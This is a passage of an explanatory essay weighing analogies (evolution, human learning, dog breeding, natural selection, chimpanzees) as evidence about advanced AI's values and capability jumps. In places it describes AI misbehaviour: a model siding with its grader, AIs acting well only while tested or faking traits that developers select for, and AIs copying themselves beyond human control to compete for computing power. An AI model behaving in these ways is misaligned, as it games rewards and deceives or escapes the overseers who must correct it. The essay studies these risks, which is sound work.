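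If a fact of this kind holds for both evolution and AI training, we can reason from it directly, and evolution is only an illustration. Yudkowsky's argument about beliefs and goals works this way because it applies to anything that pursues goals and can notice its failures. Pope's rule is that nothing connects the two cases if the fact behind the human leap doesn't hold for AI.

But scientists often use an analogy before they know what the two systems have in common. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts Norton's account of Galileo but objects that it gives little help in these less certain cases. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists thought that hydrogen might emit light at particular frequencies for the same sort of reason that a tuning fork produces particular notes. They had no separate evidence for a shared mechanism. They hoped to find one by looking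 for whole-number ratios between the frequencies, which was worth trying even though the idea failed.

For such cases, Bartha keeps the rule against critical disanalogies and adds that we must know that the target shares at least one critical feature of the source. If an argument passes both tests, its conclusion is worth investigating. So Bartha's tests apply instead of Pope's rule if we don't know what caused the human leap.

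The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Pope's rule would throw out most arguments from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that people use to predict a new one. This seems wrong, because people mostly use reference classes when they don't know the causes in detail. A planner might expect a new railway to go over budget because most earlier railways did, without knowing exactly why. If it turned out that every earlier overrun came from a steel shortage that has since ended, the planner should stop using those cases. Pope's rule only excludes the human leap on the same grounds, that its known mechanism differs from the one in the new case.

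Mowshowitz has a better objection. If civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely worry less about a leap in AI. So the leap that did happen must be some reason to worry more. We can write this with probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that intelligent systems tend to leap in general, and let L be the fact that humans did. Then

odds of G after learning L = odds of G before × P(L | G) ÷ P(L | not G).

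Suppose G starts at even odds and would make the human leap certain. If the leap had only a 10 per cent chance without G, observing it raises G's probability to 91 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance anyway, G's probability rises only to 53 per cent. Pope holds that the bottleneck made the leap close to inevitable with or without a general tendency, and that the gradual history Mowshowitz describes is nearly impossible. Mowshowitz is right that the leap provides some evidence for G, but how much depends on how sure we are that Pope's explanation is right.

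### Animals have culture too

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks we should not be very sure of this. Animals had ways to pass on what they learned long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind for their offspring. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, so they seem to help monkeys learn by imitation. If passing on knowledge was so useful and so easy to evolve, it's odd that animals gained so little of the benefit before humans arrived.

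The calculation still fails if we accept the reasonable reply that speech conveys far more than imitation, which shows how to do a thing but not why it works. On Pope's numbers, a species needs to keep only a tiny fraction of what it learns for culture to outpace its genes. A young chimpanzee that learns from its mother how to crack nuts with a stone has probably kept more than one part in 100 million of what she knew, and chimpanzees have done this for a very long time without any leap in ability.

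Kulveit suggests other possible causes, including fire, trade and symbolic language. Perhaps our ancestors could already pass on plenty of knowledge and lacked one particular short idea that would make culture grow rapidly. Such a leap would be hard to predict, and nobody can rule out an equivalent in AI development. Kulveit concludes only that people understand the human case too poorly to use Pope's rule, not that AI will leap.

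He also questions whether AI is free of the bottleneck. Developers keep what a model learns in training, but when a user explained something new to GPT-4 in 2023, the model did not retain it in the next chat.

In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described what Pope's explanation leaves out. He thinks open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas build on earlier ones without limit. Pope explains how ideas pass from one generation to the next. But a culture would not progress if it passed on good and bad ideas alike, or if it passed on the same few good ideas forever. Humans can often tell whether an idea is coherent before anyone tests it, which is how mathematicians built whole fields without an outside teacher.

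This fits the chimpanzees better, since they pass on nut-cracking but haven't built much on it. The bottleneck for AIs might then be that they rely on humans to select and build up ideas, and an AI that could do all of this alone might improve very quickly. A leap is worth taking seriously by Bartha's tests, because AIs clearly generate ideas and none of the other ingredients is known to be out of their reach.

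### What AI's record shows

Byrnes's argument assumed that the language models of the time could not learn autonomously in this way, though future AI might. The premise soon became dated. In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The same month, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, described their paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

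It is hard to see how an AI could do this without generating many ideas, dropping the bad ones and building on the rest. This is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. There is no such check for a military strategy, and usually no quick one for a theory in biology. A proof found in one run doesn't make the model better at the next problem unless somebody trains it on the result or gives it the notes. AI can now generate, select and build on ideas to some extent, at least in mathematics, but perhaps not yet with the open-ended accumulation that Byrnes had in mind.

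METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, or grows roughly tenfold per year. The task length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

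Some models do jump ahead of the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. At METR's rate of doubling, seven months corresponds to about a fourfold increase. The two organisations measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the jump is far smaller than the change that separated humans from other apes.

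The record is evidence against the prediction that a sharp left turn would come before AIs could do a day's skilled work or settle famous conjectures. Soares wrote in 2022 that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a leap. He didn't say which thresholds, so it's hard to tell whether AI has passed them.

A smooth trend can't rule out a later leap. It continues only as long as its causes do, and it doesn't show what would happen if a remaining bottleneck were removed. Pope's own account of human history is an example. Our ancestors' brains improved smoothly for a long time, but this made little difference until culture began to accumulate. Someone who plotted brain size up to that point would have had no warning of the leap.

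Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. If ability grows tenfold in a year, an AI could go within a few months from usefully assisting with AI research to doing most of it alone, with no break in the trend. METR's figures have little bearing on Soares's second claim, because a model can finish a 27-hour task whether or not it shares its developers' goals.

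## Human learning and domesticated animals as evidence about AI

Quintin Pope rejects evolution as evidence about AI, but he thinks the way a person's values develop over a lifetime of learning is good evidence.

Steven Byrnes had already proposed this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason roughly as broadly as people do). He matched evolution to the engineers, the human genome to the code they write to train and run an AI, a lifetime's learning to the training, and an adult to the trained model. Byrnes expected people to keep designing learning methods themselves, because they had designed all the well-known ones. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't run an automated search through generations of flying machines.

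In Hesse's layout the new analogy looks like this:

| A person's lifetime (source) | ← horizontal relation → | AI training (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| genes set up the brain's learning and its inborn drives | known likeness | engineers write the code and choose the rewards |
| learning changes the brain directly | known likeness | gradient descent changes the parameters directly |
| adults keep learning | known difference | a released model's parameters usually stay fixed |
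| adults value things like those they found rewarding | likeness to infer | AIs value things like those that training rewarded |
| ↕ vertical relation: reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it | | ↕ vertical relation: does a similar cause operate here? |

Pope prefers human learning to evolution as evidence about AI, partly because learning acts directly on the brain. Brains and large neural networks also both have vast numbers of adjustable parts, while a genome has far fewer. Researchers can study billions of living people with different experiences, whereas humans evolved only once. Pope roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 per cent of our evidence about how an AI's values will relate to its training, and evolution 4 per cent. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI itself.

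The billions of people are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because nearly all of them have the same inborn drives. They show how values vary with experience, but not how values would vary with a very different set of rewards. For example, a snake with human intelligence could take the same chemistry lessons as human children and still grow up to want different things.

### What people come to want

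Someone who grew up loving a dog probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks this would stay true if that person became enormously powerful. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family, so he doesn't claim that people maximise their own reward. The analogy therefore predicts that an AI will value the kinds of thing that training rewarded, and will mostly not want the reward itself.

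The late version of o3, which sided with its grader, fits this prediction badly. One could answer that a grader is more like a teacher than like pleasure, and that students who have taken exams for years often learn to study for the exam. But then the human evidence fits both outcomes, so someone has to say in advance which human case matches the training.

Some human values are also hard to trace to any reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cares about how many good lives there will be in the distant future, something nobody could have experienced as a child. One explanation is that people developed such ideas over thousands of years of culture. On this view, developers could train an AI to imitate the thinking behind them. But if this is right, people can reason their way to new values long after childhood, and perhaps AIs can too.

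### The story of Ev

Byrnes later told a story in which human history has a designer, Ev, who wants humans to leave many descendants. She gives them brains that learn and drives that steer the learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She then leaves, and when she returns 100,000 years later, people have invented diet cola and contraception.

This version avoids several objections to the argument from evolution. Ev has a goal, which answers the objection that evolution never had a target. She chooses the drives, as developers choose rewards, and learning then shapes each brain directly. The same learner also meets the new option, since a person can learn to enjoy sweetness from sugar and switch to diet cola at 40. The story still predicts that learners will follow what their rewards taught them even where it differs from the designer's purpose, and that the difference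 may stay small until they invent new options.

But Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers test their models, monitor them after release and can retrain them. This is a critical disanalogy if supervision would have kept Ev's humans on course, which depends on how she would have supervised them. If she had come back every ten years to count the humans, she would have seen little wrong for almost the entire period, because reliable contraception is so recent. She would have learned far more by giving a few early humans the pill and watching what they did with it. Developers can run this kind of test and change the rewards if they dislike the result.

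Unlike Ev's humans, though, an AI may notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Supervision also has to keep up with the learner. If AIs could do a century's worth of research in a month, a monthly check would be like a visit from Ev every hundred years.

### Learning from human text

Language models learn from text that humans wrote, which gives them a link to humans that the story of Ev leaves out. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text accurately involves producing realistic conversations between people. On their account, later training brings out and refines one of these characters, the assistant.

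The argument from humans to language models is stronger than most analogies because the source (humans) helped produce the target (the model) by writing the text it was trained on. If a book has a misprint, we can infer that a photocopy has it too, without listing other similarities between them. But a photocopy reproduces only what is on the page, and a model may likewise learn only what is in the text. It could learn that people who call themselves useless tend to give up easily, without having whatever makes people give up.

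Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether a language model trained on one part of a human character also acquires other parts. They started from Aaron Beck's theory of core beliefs, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate reactions as well as how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events.

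The team wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, with a version of each reaction for six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They then tested each model on a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with one possible reply per belief, and counted the reply with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer.

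On the parts of the questionnaire that training had not covered, such as coping and memory, the models chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this shift. A gloomy or cheerful tone alone does not explain it, because when the models chose a reply with the right tone, it expressed the trained belief about half the time, and picking evenly among the three beliefs with that tone would have given a third. Models trained to react as if incapable were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

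The training examples contained only immediate reactions, so the models must have learned elsewhere which ways of coping go with them. They most likely learned this from human text, although the experiment didn't vary the text that the models first learned from. The models also fitted Beck's theory more neatly than people did. Among 515 adults who took a shorter version of the test, a person who chose one negative belief in some situations was barely more likely to choose it again in others than to choose a different negative belief. The models may have fitted the theory better only because each was given a single belief. They may also have learned from text about psychology as well as from the way people talk.

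Later training seems to make language models less like humans. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted about 26 million responses that 208,021 people had given in psychology experiments. Models that had only learned to predict text almost always did better than versions that developers had trained further. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But for instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

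A model that describes itself in human terms may not act accordingly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared how 12 models described their own personalities with how they behaved in psychological tasks, and reports a dissociation between the two. Wu's models changed their behaviour only after researchers deliberately trained a belief into them. Human psychology is therefore a reasonable first guess about a model when the trait appears in text and later training has not changed it, but a poor guide to motives that later training creates, such as a wish to please a grader.

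### Breeding dogs

Selective breeding has one advantage over evolution and human learning as a source of analogies for AI, which is that breeders, like AI developers, choose which behaviour to favour. Nobody chooses which experiences a person's brain finds rewarding. Human brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating, but a developer can choose not to reward them.

Dogs are fairly reassuring evidence by this comparison. They don't try to have as many descendants as possible any more than people do, but their breeders mostly wanted friendly and useful animals, and got them. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression.

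Gradient descent should be better than breeding at producing the behaviour that people want, because it calculates useful changes, while a breeder has to wait for them to appear. A language model, unlike a dog, can also represent what its developers want.

The analogy is weakest for AIs that are much more capable than people. No dog has ever been able to outwit its breeder, so dogs provide no evidence about whether friendliness would survive in an animal that could. A superintelligent dog might still love human company but decide to replace its owner with someone who played with it more. Domesticated animals are also a biased sample, because they exclude species such as zebras, which people have tried and largely failed to domesticate.

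### Are AIs under natural selection?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AIs will be under actual natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Offspring resemble their parents in the traits that make the difference.

AI systems differ, companies keep and copy the more successful ones, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks sees no reason why the exceptions, such as altruism towards relatives, would apply between advanced AIs and humans. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AIs best help them compete with their rivals, and thinks these AIs will tend to deceive and seek power.

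According to this argument, one law covers both animals and AIs. A difference such as that between silicon and carbon is therefore relevant only if it affects one of the three conditions. A critic must show either that AIs fail a condition or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the law.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AIs can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection without becoming selfish. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet breeders have often selected for obedience and meekness, and killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The conditions imply only that traits which help a thing get copied will spread. Selfishness spreads in the wild because selection there is blind, with nobody deciding which animals reproduce. The prediction that AIs will be selfish therefore still relies on an analogy with wild animals, and human control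 over which AIs get copied is a critical disanalogy.

Competition might force companies to copy dangerous AIs even if no company wanted to. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many uses and engineers understand little of how it works internally. But they point out that plant breeders improved crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they occasionally produced poisonous potatoes.

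A capable AI might also work out which traits its developers select for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich think this is close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. But they seem to overlook that selfishness could first arise by accident, and selection on visible behaviour wouldn't remove it if it stayed hidden. Darwin wrote of breeders that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Still, this would explain only how a selfish AI survives selection, and Hendrycks needs to explain why selfishness would become more common.

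Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour selfish AIs in one case, where AIs copy themselves without human control, vary, and compete for money and computing power. Such AIs would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AIs to kill just as people have bred dogs to fight.

### Why a chimpanzee?

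Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The young animal may be charming, but however well you raise it, it could tear your face off as an adult. Matthew Barnett, a critic of such analogies, asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. People raise both animals, but the two suggest opposite conclusions, so if only taste decides between them, the choice of animal determines the conclusion.

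The causes of each animal's temperament give a reason to choose between chimpanzees and retrievers as analogies for AI. Chimpanzees stay dangerous after a kind upbringing because upbringing doesn't alter the inherited part of their temperament. Retrievers are gentle largely because people selected their ancestors for gentleness. AI training changes the parameters that produce the behaviour, and developers choose what to reward, so on this point it is closer to breeding retrievers than to raising a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee is still a good reason to doubt that treating an AI kindly will be enough to make it kind. It also shows that an animal can look tame before it is strong enough to do harm, and the same could be true of AIs however developers train them.

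Barnett advises people to rely much less on analogies and to argue directly about AI. When they do use analogies to estimate how likely something is, he wants them to look for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the pattern.

### Several sources at once

Nora Ammann, co-founder of the research group PIBBSS, suggests a different remedy, which is to study future AIs through several analogies at once, since nobody can experiment on them yet. In *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she advised being suspicious of any single analogy but more confident in a conclusion that several independent analogies support.

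Archaeologists face a similar problem, since they can't observe the societies they study. In 1967 Lewis Binford considered some small pits full of charred corncobs in the Mississippi valley. Several Native American peoples had smoked hides over pits like these, so he inferred that the makers of the old pits had done the same. A critic pointed to people who used similar pits to blacken pottery. The philosopher Alison Wylie recommends looking for more sources in such cases and also checking the conclusion against the remains.

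The philosopher Adrian Currie compares this reasoning to the way biologists use living species to learn about extinct ones. Biologists have to allow for common ancestry. A thousand species of bat fly, but they inherited their wings from one ancestor, so they are evidence that flight evolved once rather than a thousand times.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each analogy points to the right answer three times out of four. If three of them are independent, their agreement on a conclusion is 27 times as likely when it is true as when it is false (3 × 3 × 3). Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong they will all support the conclusion whether or not it is true. The figure for three analogies becomes

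(0.8 × 0.75³ + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.25³ + 0.2) ≈ 2.5.

A single analogy would give 2, so the other two add very little. Ten analogies that agree would give only about 1.2, because that much agreement is more likely to come from the shared mistake.

The sources that people use for AI are far from independent. The argument from evolution and the story of Ev both rely on the same evidence, contraception and sweeteners. Humans, chimpanzees and dogs are all mammals, and they inherited much of their brains' reward systems from common ancestors. Ammann acknowledges that her whole approach assumes that intelligence follows similar principles in any system. If that assumption is false, agreement among a hundred kinds of animal would be weak evidence about AI.

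Sources that disagree can be more useful than sources that agree, because the difference between them may reveal a cause. Wolves and dogs are closely related enough to interbreed, but a wolf that people raise from a pup does not become a dog. This suggests that selection produced differences that upbringing alone could not.
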